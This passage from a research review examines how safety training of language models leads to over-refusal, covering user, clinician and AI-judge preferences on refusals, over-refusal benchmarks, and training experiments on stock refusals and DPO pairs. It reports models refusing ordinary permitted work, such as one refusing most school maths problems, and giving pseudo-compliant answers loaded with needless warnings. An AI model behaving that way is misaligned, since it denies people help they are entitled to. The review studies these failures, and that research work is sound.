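where $Y(1)$ is what the user would do after a refusal and $Y(0)$ what the same user would do after an answer. The result is the average change in the chance of continuing for the conversations that actually got a refusal. The main estimator adjusts for the prompt's content and risk score, and a cross-check pairs near-identical prompts that got different treatment.

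The study covers 15 models in 19 model-log combinations, 13 of which had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of those 13, a refusal reduced the chance of another message by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points. The other six showed no distinguishable effect. For GPT-4.1-mini, the estimated change was −0.2 points (95% interval: −0.7 to +0.3), so any effect there must be tiny.

The effect also depended on who was using the model. The penalty for refusals by GPT-4o was 7.6 points in WildChat's general traffic but 2.9 points in a sample with more risky prompts. For the GPT-4 versions from March 2023, November 2023 and January 2024, the penalty fell from 17.4 to 13.4 to 9.8 points. Adjusting for prompts sometimes made a large difference. For Koala-13b, an early open model, the unadjusted gap was 21 points, while the adjusted gap was about 3 points and not statistically significant.

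A rise in messages isn't always a good sign. In the risky sample, the estimated gain for GPT-3.5-turbo was 8.2 points, although the interval was wide and included zero. Kireyev found that 78% of the non-empty messages those users sent after a refusal repeated or escalated the refused request. A user who gives up on a harmful request counts as a loss, so a developer who used continued chatting as a preference label would penalize the model for turning that user away and reward it for giving in to users who persist.

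For one GPT-4 version, terse refusals carried a penalty of 16.6 points and long ones 9.6. This agrees with Pasch's finding that voters prefer longer refusals, but Kireyev treats the comparison only as a first check. The model may have given terse and long refusals to different kinds of prompts.

Refusals may also affect which prompts people enter. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) modeled Arena users' choice between safe and risky prompts together with their choice of model in *User preferences for large language model refusals*. If people stop making risky requests to models that refuse them, the remaining votes and logs come from an unrepresentative group.

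### Whether expert votes are safer

Experts might be better at spotting harm in well-written answers. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, studied 26,804 votes by more than 700 clinicians on medical answers from 13 language models. The clinicians didn't know which model wrote each answer. They also rated answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy, which let the researchers check votes against the same clinician's safety ratings in 5,168 comparisons.

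| Criterion | Chosen answer rated higher | Rated equal | Chosen answer rated lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |

The paper emphasizes the share of votes with no positive safety signal, which is the sum of the last two columns. This share ranges from 39.0% for accuracy to 46.0% for harmlessness. In 19.8% of votes, the chosen answer had no advantage on any criterion.

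But in nearly all of the votes without a positive signal, the clinician rated both answers equally. When the ratings differed, clinicians voted for the answer they rated less harmful 93% of the time and the one they rated more accurate 97% of the time. These percentages may be too high, because a clinician who liked an answer overall may have rated it more generously on everything.

In training, votes between equally safe answers still raise the weight on quality, just as the ordinary pairs did in the two-feature reward. So even if clinicians almost never prefer the more harmful answer, their votes can still put too much weight on writing.

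Elhassan and colleagues also tried to predict the votes from different sets of features. Harmlessness and accuracy ratings gave a pseudo-$R^2$ (a measure of how well a model fits, where 0 means no better than guessing) of 0.55. Length, clarity and completeness gave 0.59, and all the features together gave 0.73. They conclude that surface features outweigh safety, but the difference is small and the two groups of features overlap heavily. Completeness is also partly a matter of safety, since a medical answer that omits a warning sign is less safe.

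The preferred answers tended to be longer, but the paper reports that 49.7% of longer answers failed on harmlessness, compared with 22.6% of shorter ones. These rates are hard to reconcile with its results for individual models, because no model had a failure rate above 18.0%. Whether an answer refused or referred the patient elsewhere explained almost none of the votes. This is only weak evidence that clinicians don't mind refusals, because the models rarely refused.

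### How AI judges treat refusals

AI judges are cheaper than experts, and developers often use them to label preference pairs. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) gave the same Arena comparisons to GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B and asked each to pick the better response or declare a tie. The last column here excludes ties because the judges declared far fewer than people did.

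| Response and judge | Won | Lost | Tied | Won, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical refusal, users | 8% | 51% | 41% | 14% |
| Ethical refusal, GPT-4o | 31% | 50% | 19% | 38% |
| Ethical refusal, Llama 3 70B | 27% | 58% | 15% | 32% |
| Technical refusal, users | 16% | 46% | 39% | 26% |
| Technical refusal, GPT-4o | 27% | 59% | 14% | 31% |
| Technical refusal, Llama 3 70B | 24% | 66% | 9% | 27% |

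Both AI judges penalized ethical refusals less than users did. They rated technical refusals about the same as users did, so a general preference for refusals or short answers doesn't explain the difference. After adjustment for length and the opposing response, an ethical refusal lowered a response's chance of winning by 32 percentage points with users, 23 with Llama and 12 with GPT-4o.

Pasch calls this a moderation bias but doesn't say whether the users or the judges are right. The judges would be better safety labelers than Arena users if the extra wins they gave were on harmful prompts, but training a model on extra wins from harmless prompts would teach it to over-refuse.

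The moderation tool flagged 30% of the prompts that led to ethical refusals. GPT-4o preferred the refusal for 31% of all these prompts. Even if it did so for 60% of the flagged prompts, it must have done so for about 19% of the unflagged ones, compared with 7% for users. GPT-4o was therefore probably lenient toward many refusals that users had good reason to dislike, although the moderation tool also misses some harmful prompts.

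To test AI preferences, Zheng and colleagues scored their five kinds of response with five reward models that ranked well on RewardBench, and had GPT-4o rate the same responses from −3 to 3. The test used their own 45 neutral queries and 440 that sound harmful, each with a benign motive, a malicious motive or none.

On the neutral queries, most of the reward models favored full and partial compliance when the motive was benign, and direct and explained refusals when it was malicious. This sensitivity to context is desirable. On the queries that sound harmful, the reward models' rankings differed. Two of the models, QRM-Gemma and a Tülu model, ranked full compliance first regardless of the motive.

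Participants preferred partial compliance to the other three ways of withholding a full answer, but reward models often ranked it last of the four. The models may rely on refusal phrases to detect that an answer withholds something, and partial answers contain none. Or the models may have scored vague answers as bad ones.

When the motive was malicious, several models ranked the direct refusal first, above the refusal with an explanation, as the "safety means low quality" hypothesis predicts. This result isn't conclusive, because some of the explanations were poor. In the jokes example, the model explained that humor is subjective and might offend someone, and a judge could reasonably prefer a refusal without that explanation.

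A more direct test is to change the wording of a response without changing its content. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) applied this test to language models acting as safety judges. In separate conditions, the researchers put an apology before a response, added a fake authoritative source, or reworded the response to make it longer without changing its meaning. Like apologies, citations are a plausible spurious feature, because safe answers about misinformation often contain them. The paper concludes that the judges were not robust to such changes.

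Developers can run the same test on a judge before using its labels by showing it two copies of each response, one with an added apology, and asking which is safer. If the order is randomized, an unbiased judge should call most pairs ties or choose each version about half the time. The test is worth repeating whenever the judge changes, since GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B are old models and a newer one may have different biases.

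### Adjusting votes for length

Arena's operators introduced style control in 2024 to separate a model's ability from its length and formatting. It is a Bradley-Terry regression with extra terms. If $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the strengths of two models and $L_A$ and $L_B$ the lengths of their responses, then with length alone

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\!\left(\theta_A - \theta_B + \gamma\,\frac{L_A - L_B}{L_A + L_B}\right)$$

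The regression estimates the models' strengths $\theta$ and the length weight $\gamma$ together from all the votes. Similar terms cover headings, lists and bold text. The operators rescale each feature to a common spread, which changes the units of $\gamma$ but not the predictions. A model's adjusted rank depends only on its $\theta$.

Suppose response A is a 40-token refusal and response B is a 400-token answer. The length feature is $(40 - 400)/(40 + 400) \approx -0.82$. With an invented weight of $\gamma = 1$ and two equally strong models, the regression predicts that the refusal wins with probability $\sigma(-0.82) \approx 0.31$.

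If refusals actually win 10% of such comparisons, the total score difference is $\ln(0.1/0.9) \approx -2.20$. The regression attributes −0.82 of this to length, so the adjustment removes more than a third of the penalty. The remaining −1.38 is attributed to the models' strengths and corresponds to a 20% win rate at equal length.

Whether adjusting for length was right depends on why the refusals lost. If voters like long responses, the adjustment corrects for a bias. But a refusal is short mainly because it doesn't contain what the user asked for. If voters were reacting to the missing help, the whole −2.20 is an effect of refusing, and the adjustment wrongly attributes part of it to length. In causal terms, length is a mediator, because refusing makes a response short and short responses may then lose votes. Controlling for length removes the part of the effect that passes through it.

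The adjusted number estimates how a refusal would do if it were as long as the answer, but models hardly ever write a 400-token refusal to a simple request. The regression therefore relies on a length weight learned mostly from ordinary answers, where extra length often means extra information.

The adjusted figures from Pasch's regressions on the Arena votes are hard to interpret. In the first study, which controlled for length, ethical refusals had a win rate 37 points lower than normal answers, a larger gap than the unadjusted 28 points. This is probably because the regression also controlled for the opponent's response. Refusals often face other refusals, which are easy to beat or tie with, so the raw difference understates the penalty. The result shows that length can't explain most of the dislike of refusals, but it doesn't measure how much of the remaining penalty is for withholding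 help.

Length adjustment can also hide improvements in refusals. Suppose a 40-token bare refusal is compared with a 120-token refusal that gives a reason and a lawful alternative. The length feature is $80/160 = 0.5$ in favor of the longer refusal, so with $\gamma = 1$ the regression predicts that it will win 62% of the time based on length alone. If it wins exactly 62% of the time, the adjusted score gives it no credit for the reason or the alternative.

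These problems have little effect on a general leaderboard, since ethical refusals made up less than 3% of the responses in Pasch's data. They matter much more in a safety dataset, where many pairs include a refusal. For such a dataset, it makes sense to report the raw win rate of refusals against answers, separately for harmful and harmless prompts, and to adjust for length only when both responses comply. To measure how length affects votes on refusals, a developer can have a model rewrite the same refusal at several lengths, without adding or removing reasons or alternatives, and then collect votes on the versions.

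## Testing the trained model for over-refusal

Testing the trained language model shows whether a bias in the labels or the reward affects the responses users get, because the model writes those responses, while reward models and judges compare existing ones. But a language model can also over-refuse for reasons unrelated to the quality gap, and the best recent experiments are mostly about those reasons.

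### What to test and what to score

A full test needs three groups of prompts. Should-refuse prompts, such as "How do I commit fraud?", measure the attack success rate. Should-respond prompts with similar wording, such as "What is fraud?", measure the rate of over-refusal. Ordinary prompts show whether safety training has affected everyday use. Skipping the ordinary prompts would be risky. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that refused 95.75% of school mathematics problems after safety training.

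A model can fail a should-respond prompt by refusing or by answering badly, with vague advice, needless warnings or half of the information the user wanted. Only bad answers are direct evidence that the model has learned that safety means low quality. A refusal may just mean that the model mistook the request for a harmful one, which could happen even after training on excellent refusals.

Measuring bad answers takes a quality score as well as a refusal count. Let $Q$ be the average quality of a model's answers, using only prompts that the model answered both before and after safety training. The loss specific to sensitive questions is then

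$$D = \big(Q^{\text{after}}_{\text{sensitive}} - Q^{\text{before}}_{\text{sensitive}}\big) - \big(Q^{\text{after}}_{\text{ordinary}} - Q^{\text{before}}_{\text{ordinary}}\big)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that quality falls from 4.0 to 3.4 on harmless but sensitive questions and from 4.2 to 4.1 on ordinary ones. Then $D = (3.4 - 4.0) - (4.1 - 4.2) = -0.5$. Subtracting the change on ordinary questions removes any general loss of ability. The averages should include only prompts the model answered both before and after training, because otherwise a model could raise its average by refusing the hardest questions.

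### XSTest, OR-Bench and FalseReject

The XSTest prompts used earlier for reward models can also test trained models. People wrote them by hand and included 200 harmful prompts to catch models that answer everything. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang et al., 2024) generated should-respond prompts automatically and on a much larger scale. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2025) added a harder test and training data, and compared the same models' average refusal rates on the three test sets.

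| Test | Should-respond prompts | Harmful prompts included | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 200 | 12.1% |
| OR-Bench | 80,000, of which about 1,000 are hard | About 600 | 6.2% |
| FalseReject | About 1,100 for testing and 15,000 for training | None | 40.5% |

Models refuse FalseReject prompts at a high rate partly because of how Zhang and colleagues selected them. One model wrote prompts that sounded harmful, a second judged whether they really were, and a pool of other models tried to answer them. A prompt stayed in only if at least one model in the pool refused it. For the test set, human annotators then picked prompts that a model could safely answer given enough context. Some of these are ambiguous rather than plainly harmless, so a cautious answer isn't always a mistake.

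Zhang and colleagues tested 29 models from early 2025 or earlier. GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered fewer than half of the prompts, while DeepSeek-R1 answered 87.5%. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) gives scores for four small open models from 2024 on XSTest and on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests.

| Released model | XSTest harmless prompts answered | AdvBench harmful prompts answered |
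|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85% | 7% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 96% | 69% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 76% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 93% | 13% |

Mistral has the best XSTest score because it rarely refuses anything. None of these scores covers the frontier models of late 2026, which may behave quite differently.

### Answers that don't refuse but don't help

The simplest way to count refusals is to search for phrases like "I'm sorry". This method misses refusals that are worded differently, and it counts bad answers as successes. Kim and Kim found many responses that looked compliant but withheld the main information or focused on risks that the question didn't raise, which they call pseudo-compliance. When asked how to shoot a goal in football, one model apologized for having no physical abilities before offering a few tips.

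To see how much the scoring method matters, they scored one model's responses to XSTest and OKTest (a similar set of harmless prompts) in four ways. Five graduate students labeled 550 responses.

| Who decided whether the model had answered | XSTest | OKTest |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge with lenient instructions | 81% | 75% |
| WildGuard | 79% | 68% |
| AI judge with strict instructions | 71% | 60% |
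| People | 74% | 58% |

The gap between the lenient and strict judges suggests that 10–15% of the responses were pseudo-compliant. The gap roughly measures bad answers, but the strict instructions also cover partial refusals. Kim and Kim published the comparison for only one of their trained models, so it can't show which kind of training data leads to worse answers.

Zhang and colleagues use three categories instead: direct refusal, safe partial compliance and full compliance. On harmless prompts, their "useful safety rate" counts both kinds of compliance as success. DeepSeek-R1 scores 99.7% on this measure, compared with 87.5% when the judge had only two categories. But an answer full of misplaced warnings could count as partial compliance under this scheme and as a refusal under Kim and Kim's strict instructions.

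Each training response in FalseReject separates the safe and unsafe readings of the question, answers the safe one, explains the concerns about the unsafe one, and closes with a reminder to be careful. A model that learns this format will refuse less often, but it may also attach warnings to questions that don't need them. Those warnings would make its answers worse, but a refusal count would show only the drop in over-refusal.

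### Training on the refusal and the reason separately

In their main experiment, Kim and Kim tested which part of a safe response causes over-refusal. They took 256 harmful prompts with safe responses from the Safety-Tuned LLaMAs dataset and used a language model to split each response into a stock refusal sentence and the reason that followed. Then they trained four base models on different versions of these responses, always mixed with the same 1,024 ordinary examples. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate one response per prompt.

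The table gives the share of XSTest's harmless prompts that each model answered, according to the strict judge.

| Safe responses in training | Average length (characters) | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal sentence only | 89 | 48% | 56% | 50% | 31% |
| Refusal sentence, then reason | 457 | 39% | 49% | 44% | 37% |
| Reason only | 361 | 71% | 75% | 68% | 65% |
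| First sentence of the reason only | 98 | 74% | 70% | 69% | 69% |

In every version, the models answered at most 6% of the prompts in each of two harmful test sets. Removing the refusal sentence raised the rate on one of those sets for three of the models, by 1 to 6 percentage points compared with the full response. The differences were smaller when GPT-5.1 was used as a second judge. Tests on disguised harmful requests showed no consistent loss of safety.

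Length doesn't explain the results. The one-sentence reasons are almost as short as the refusal sentences, yet the models trained on them answered 14 to 38 percentage points more of the harmless prompts. With 250 prompts, a score near 70% has a margin of error of about 6 points, so differences of this size are unlikely to be due to chance.

The second row counts against the idea that poor refusals cause over-refusal. A refusal with a reason is better than a bare refusal, but adding the reason made over-refusal worse in three of the four models. The two bad versions share a stock opening.

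Further experiments on Llama-3.1-8B support this reading. Moving the refusal sentence from the beginning to the end of the response raised the XSTest score from 39% to 60%. Replacing the stock sentence with 15 different wordings raised it from 39% to 55%. Kim and Kim also put "Thank you for asking!" before the reason-only responses, and the score fell from 71% to 44%, even though the phrase isn't a refusal.

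One likely explanation is that a fixed opening makes training too easy. The model can learn to produce the familiar words whenever the prompt contains a word like "kill". A refusal that gives a specific reason, such as counterfeiting or arson, has to fit the request, so the model must use more of the prompt to predict it. The forced-apology experiments by Qi and colleagues also show how much a response depends on its opening words.

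Adding safety examples worsened over-refusal when the responses were bare refusal sentences. As the number of examples rose from 256 to 2,048, the Llama model trained on these responses went from answering 48% of the XSTest prompts to 16%. When the responses gave only reasons, the share barely changed, from 71% to 70%. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) also link repetitive refusals to over-refusal in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*. They found less variety in the two-word sequences of safety data (0.048) than in those of general instruction data (0.205).

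Another of Kim and Kim's comparisons comes closer to varying the quality of a safe response without changing its safety. They wrote a generic version of each reason, which called "this kind of behavior" illegal, and a specific version, which named the act, such as counterfeiting money. Models trained on the specific reasons answered a higher percentage of XSTest prompts, by 10 to 14 points. The Llama, Mistral and Gemma models trained on specific reasons also answered 5–8% of the prompts in one set of harmful test prompts, compared with 2–3% for those trained on generic reasons.

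Specific reasons are more useful to a reader, so this is some evidence that better safe responses reduce over-refusal. But naming the act also ties the response more closely to the meaning of the prompt, which could help the model even if the responses were no better to read. The experiment can't separate these two effects.

### Harmless wording tied to refusing

A harmful request usually contains harmless material. For example, "Explain the steps to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal sensitive documents" asks for steps and mentions a filing cabinet and documents, all of which are harmless on their own. Training pairs the whole request with a refusal that doesn't identify the harmful part. Xue and colleagues call the harmless parts refusal triggers.

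The test used GPT-4o to remove the harmful intent from each training prompt and keep the rest. The filing-cabinet request became a question about how to retrieve documents "legally and securely". Before safety training, a Llama 3 model without safeguards refused 3.6% of these cleaned-up prompts. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them. After training on refusals and examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, it refused 71.4%. This last model refused 45.4% of looser rewrites that dropped several of the original details, so refusals became less common as the wording moved away from the training prompts.

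Xue and colleagues then paired the cleaned-up prompts with helpful answers and tried them as training data. They compared 248 of these examples with about 22,000 from Alpaca, taking the harmful prompts and their refusals from the same dataset in both cases.

| Llama 3 without safeguards | Before training | Trained with Alpaca | Trained with cleaned-up prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused: everyday requests (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
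| Refused: school mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Refused: hard OR-Bench prompts | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Attack success rate (SorryBench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The refusals didn't change, so better refusals can't explain these differences. The improvement came from teaching the model how to respond to harmless versions of the same requests. It also reduced safety, and the model still refused far more than it had before training.

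The two sets of ordinary examples differ in size and content as well as in their similarity to the harmful prompts. A better-controlled comparison replaced the close rewrites with looser ones. Refusals of everyday requests rose from 21.1% to 54.6% or 60.3%, depending on how loose the rewrites were, while the attack success rate fell from 8.0% to 3.5% or 4.2%. So close rewrites reduce over-refusal, but part of the reduction comes from the model refusing less in general.

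Refusing 96% of mathematics problems suggests an unusually heavy-handed training setup. When Xue and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a rule-based reward instead of imitation, neither version of the model refused any of those problems. The two versions still differed on hard OR-Bench prompts, refusing 98.5% with Alpaca and 57.1% with the cleaned-up prompts. All these rates come from searching for refusal phrases, so they don't measure the quality of the answers.

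Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, also trace over-refusal to the prompts. They trained three models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful prompts, for which GPT-4o had written the safe responses. As refusals of harmful prompts increased, refusals of similar-sounding harmless prompts increased too, to more than 20%. Their analysis describes how training on a harmful prompt $x$ affects another prompt $x'$:

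$$\Delta P(\text{refusal} \mid x') \propto K(x', x)$$

Here $K$ measures how much a training step on one prompt changes the model's output on another. It stayed high between harmful and similar-sounding harmless prompts throughout safety training, so each step that taught the model to refuse a harmful prompt also made it more likely to refuse the similar harmless ones.

Their remedy, contrastive refinement, adds a stage before ordinary safety training. Using 500 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that sound harmful, this stage pushes the model's internal representations of the two groups apart, with the later layers frozen. Lu and colleagues report less over-refusal with little loss of safety or general ability. The 250 harmless prompts came from XSTest, which is also one of their five tests of over-refusal, so the other four are better evidence. The method doesn't change the responses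 used in safety training, so its success is another sign that much over-refusal comes from the model confusing harmless prompts with harmful ones.

### Stronger teachers and the POROver results

An older result seems to favor higher-quality safe responses. *POROver* (Karaman, Zabir et al., 2025; first released in 2024) trained Llama-3.1-8B on safe responses from one of two teacher models. The model answered 11.1% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts after training on GPT-3.5's responses and 57.6% after training on GPT-4o's, and it was about equally safe in both cases.

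| | GPT-3.5 as teacher | GPT-4o as teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Safety examples | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Average length of a safe response | 60 words | 197 words |
| Selection | Responses from an earlier dataset, checked by people | Best of eight, according to a reward model's safety score |
| Harmless OR-Bench prompts answered | 11.1% | 57.6% |

The two training sets differ in almost every way, so the 46-point difference can't measure the effect of response quality. Karaman and colleagues chose the set sizes to compare models at equal safety, because 2,000 GPT-4o responses left the model less safe than 2,000 GPT-3.5 responses. The comparison is fair for a developer who wants a given level of safety, but it doesn't show which property of the GPT-4o responses helped.

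Kim and Kim's experiment suggests that the uniform openings of the GPT-3.5 responses may have done more harm than any lack of content, although Karaman and colleagues didn't test this. Both studies used the same dataset, and Kim and Kim found that 1,922 of its 2,163 responses open with a refusal phrase and continue with an explanation, so most were not bare refusals.

Before training on any safety examples, the model answered 92.0% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts, and 91.6% of its responses to the harmful ones were safe. Training on GPT-4o's responses raised the safety figure to 98.6% but lowered the share of harmless prompts answered by about 34 percentage points. Stronger teachers reduced the over-refusal caused by safety training but did not prevent it.

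POROver is a second stage of training that uses DPO. For harmless prompts that the model had refused, the chosen response was a helpful answer from GPT-4o and the rejected one was the model's own refusal. For harmful prompts, the chosen response was the safest one from GPT-4o and the rejected one was the least safe. This second stage raised the share of harmless OR-Bench prompts answered from 57.6% to 82.1%, while the share of safe responses to harmful prompts fell slightly, from 98.6% to 97.9%. Training without the harmful prompts reduced safety sharply.

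On XSTest, the same training raised the score only from 89.2% to 90.8%, or four more prompts out of 250. Karaman and colleagues attribute this small gain to the high starting score. Another possible reason is that the new training prompts came from OR-Bench's larger collection, with the test prompts removed. The OR-Bench gain may therefore partly reflect training on similar prompts.

### Whether safety training lowers answer quality

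Measurements of answer quality mostly cover ordinary prompts, where safety training seems to do little harm. Karaman and colleagues used AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general requests on which an AI judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. Their model won 39.3% of comparisons before they added GPT-4o's safety examples and between 38.7% and 39.6% afterward, all within the margin of error. Kim and Kim found no consistent difference between their model versions on six tests of knowledge and reasoning.

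These results are evidence against a general loss of quality, but they don't rule out a loss confined to sensitive subjects. The toy reward with a separate quality weight for harmful prompts showed how a model could write well on ordinary requests and still favor curt responses elsewhere. Detecting this would require measuring the first bracket of $D$, which neither study reports.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the quality gap on a trained model. Most use supervised fine-tuning, which has no rejected response and therefore no gap. POROver uses preference pairs but doesn't vary the quality of the safe responses. Other studies change several things at once. For example, *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) reports a better balance when refusals include the information behind the decision, but the method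 also gives harmful training examples different weights. As recently as October 2026, *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) stated that the reasons correctly labeled safety data leads to over-refusal were poorly understood.

A direct experiment on a small model would take fairly little compute. Researchers would build two sets of preference pairs with the same harmful prompts and the same rejected answers. The chosen refusals would be curt in one set and would give a reason and a lawful alternative in the other, with equally varied openings in both. A third set, with long refusals that add nothing useful, would separate the effect of usefulness from that of length. They would train a model on each set with DPO until all three had the same attack success rate, then compare over-refusal and $D$. If the long, empty refusals led to worse answers on sensitive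 harmless questions than useful refusals of the same length, length could not explain the difference. If only the curt refusals led to worse answers, length would be the more likely cause. If over-refusal changed but $D$ did not, the model would more likely have confused harmless prompts with harmful ones.

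## Choosing and rewriting the responses in each pair

Developers building safety pairs have to decide who writes the safe and unsafe responses and how similar the two should be. The experiments in *More is Less* show that trying to close the quality gap by having a strong model write excellent safe responses can fail badly, although wrong labels may have caused part of the failure.

### A stronger model's responses against the model's own

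Wang and colleagues trained six Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They first trained each model to imitate 50,000 general examples and 50,000 safety examples, then used DPO on response pairs for 10,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. They kept the prompts the same but varied the source of the responses and the labeling method. They tested the models on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. GPT-4o rated each response from 1 to 5 for harm, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack.

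| Chosen response | Rejected response | Attack success, Llama-3.1-8B | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by people in the original dataset | Model's own | 64% | 56.5% |
| GPT-4o's | Model's own | 56% | 53.8% |
| A larger open model's | Model's own | 50% | 54.8% |
| Best of six small models' | Worst of the same six | 26% | 28.3% |
| Best of eleven models' | Worst of the same eleven | 30% | 22.2% |
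| Chosen by people | Rejected by people | 27% | 25.7% |
| Best of the model's own | Worst of the model's own | 16% | 14.3% |

In the rows with "best" and "worst", a reward model ranked the responses. Pairs made entirely from the model's own responses gave the lowest attack success rate for all six models. With 100 test prompts, the difference between 16% and 27% could be due to chance for a single model, but chance is unlikely to favor the same method for all six. The difference between 16% and 56% is far too large to be due to chance.

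A quality gap in favor of the safe side, which the GPT-4o pairs presumably had, can therefore fail too.

Standard benchmarks wouldn't have revealed the problem. When Wang and colleagues used the same methods to build pairs from general prompts, Llama-3.1-8B averaged between 56% and 58% on five tests of knowledge and reasoning, wherever the responses came from.

A model can have a low attack success rate and still write poor refusals. In one example, the model trained on its own responses told the user that the request was "not appropriate for this platform" and pointed to the terms of service. The study didn't measure over-refusal.

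### The separability curve

Wang and colleagues suspected that the models had learned to recognize who wrote each response. To check, they trained a linear classifier to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. On the GPT-4o pairs, it gave nearly all chosen responses a score close to 1 and nearly all rejected ones a score close to 0. On the pairs made from a model's own responses, the scores overlapped.

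They then plotted attack success against the classifier's loss for all the trained models. Attack success was high where the loss was very low, fell to a minimum at a moderate loss, and rose again where the loss was high. They argue that when the loss is very low, the model can satisfy DPO by preferring GPT-4o's style to its own, without learning anything about safety. When the loss is high, the two responses are so similar that the label may be inconsistent or have little to do with safety.

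The DPO loss helps explain why an easy shortcut, such as recognizing who wrote each response, can keep a model from learning the intended lesson. The loss scales each pair's gradient by $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the chosen response's lead in implicit reward. This factor falls from 0.27 at $m = 1$ to 0.0025 at $m = 6$, so the model soon learns little from a pair it can separate by the shortcut. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) makes the same point about pairs with a large quality gap, which contribute little to training once the model separates them easily.

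Simple style differences don't seem to be the shortcut. The researchers tested three corrections on the pairs that combined a human-chosen response with a model's own. Without correction, the attack success rate was 51%, which matches the result for Llama-2-7B.

| Correction | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Match the average length of chosen and rejected responses | 49% |
| Remove stray markers, bullets and other formatting | 60% |
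| Keep only pairs with equal relevance scores | 53% |

Each rate has a margin of error of about 10 points, so none of the corrections clearly helped or hurt. An audit of length and formatting alone could miss this kind of shortcut, so it is worth training the second classifier, which uses the words in the responses.

### Wrong labels as another explanation

In the first three rows of the main table, GPT-4o's response is always labeled as preferred over the model's own, even if the model's own response was a good refusal. All six models had already been trained on safety examples, so they probably wrote some good refusals, which DPO then trained them to avoid.

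As described earlier, GPT-4o-mini labeled both responses unsafe in about 82% of PKU-SafeRLHF pairs. If the pairs for the 10,000 prompts had a similar mix, many of the human-chosen responses were also harmful.

But harmful chosen responses can't be the whole explanation. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same human-chosen responses gave an attack success rate of 27% when paired with human-rejected responses and 64% when paired with rejected responses from the model itself. This could be because some of the model's responses were safer than the chosen ones, or because the model could recognize its own writing.

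The pools ranked by a reward model help separate these explanations. They mix responses from six or eleven models, and the larger pool includes GPT-4o. Training on them reduced average attack success to 28.3% and 22.2%, close to the result for human-labeled pairs. These figures are roughly 65% to 80% of the way from the result for GPT-4o pairs to that for pairs made from a model's own responses. Mixing responses from different models is therefore much less harmful when something checks which response is better.

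Ranking the pool corrected labels, but it also weakened the shortcut by making the writer a less reliable clue to the label. A cleaner test would use only GPT-4o and the target model as writers and use a reward model to choose the preferred response. Wang and colleagues describe this variant but omit it from their full table of safety results. Wrong labels could explain much of the failure, and mixing writers may account for the remaining difference of 8 to 14 points.

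Developers can check the labels as part of training. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, describe SafeDPO, a variant of DPO that uses separate safety labels. It swaps the two responses if the preferred one is unsafe and the other is safe, and drops pairs in which both are unsafe.

*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compared two sources for the chosen refusals, using the model's ordinary response as the rejected one. Training on human-written refusals made the model refuse too often and lose earlier abilities. Refusals that the model wrote itself, prompted by a system instruction, had neither effect. The report points to the high perplexity of the human-written refusals as an explanation.

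*Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) used a safer model's answers as the chosen responses and the original model's as the rejected ones. DPO alone improved safety but made the writing worse. Training the model to imitate the safer answers before DPO made its responses fluent and safe. So responses from another model don't always leave the trained model unsafe, but DPO may work poorly if the trained model has never written anything like them.

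### Why models forget stock refusals

Models can lose safe behavior after further training on harmless data. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this happens because a model learns a stock refusal much as it would learn any fixed string of words, with little connection to the prompt.

Researchers trained a model to answer harmful prompts with either one fixed refusal or one fluent but unrelated sentence. Within about 100 steps, it reproduced either sentence almost perfectly, even for harmful prompts it hadn't seen. It never reproduced responses written for specific prompts as closely, but the difference is partly due to the measure, because a model can't guess the exact wording of a response it hasn't seen.

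In a second, more informative measurement, the researchers calculated how much one training step on each kind of response to four harmful prompts would change the model's output layer.

| Response to learn | Loss | Size of the push |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 6.74 | 58.6 |
| Arbitrary fixed string | 7.09 | 54.4 |
| Fixed refusal with a general explanation | 4.30 | 26.2 |
| Response written for the prompt | 1.23 | 7.3 |

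The fixed refusal was almost as far from the model's usual output as an arbitrary string, while the specific responses were much closer. The specific responses were also longer, and the test doesn't separate the effect of length from that of specificity.

To measure forgetting, the researchers first trained Llama-3-8B to imitate safe responses to 1,000 harmful prompts and the responses in 9,000 harmless examples, instead of using preference pairs. They then trained it on 10,000 more harmless examples. The table shows the share of AdvBench responses that a judge rated at least 3 out of 5 for harm.

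| Safe responses in training | Before further training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusals | 41.9% | 79.8% |
| An existing chat model's usual responses | 37.7% | 68.7% |
| Explanations written for each prompt | 35.1% | 60.6% |

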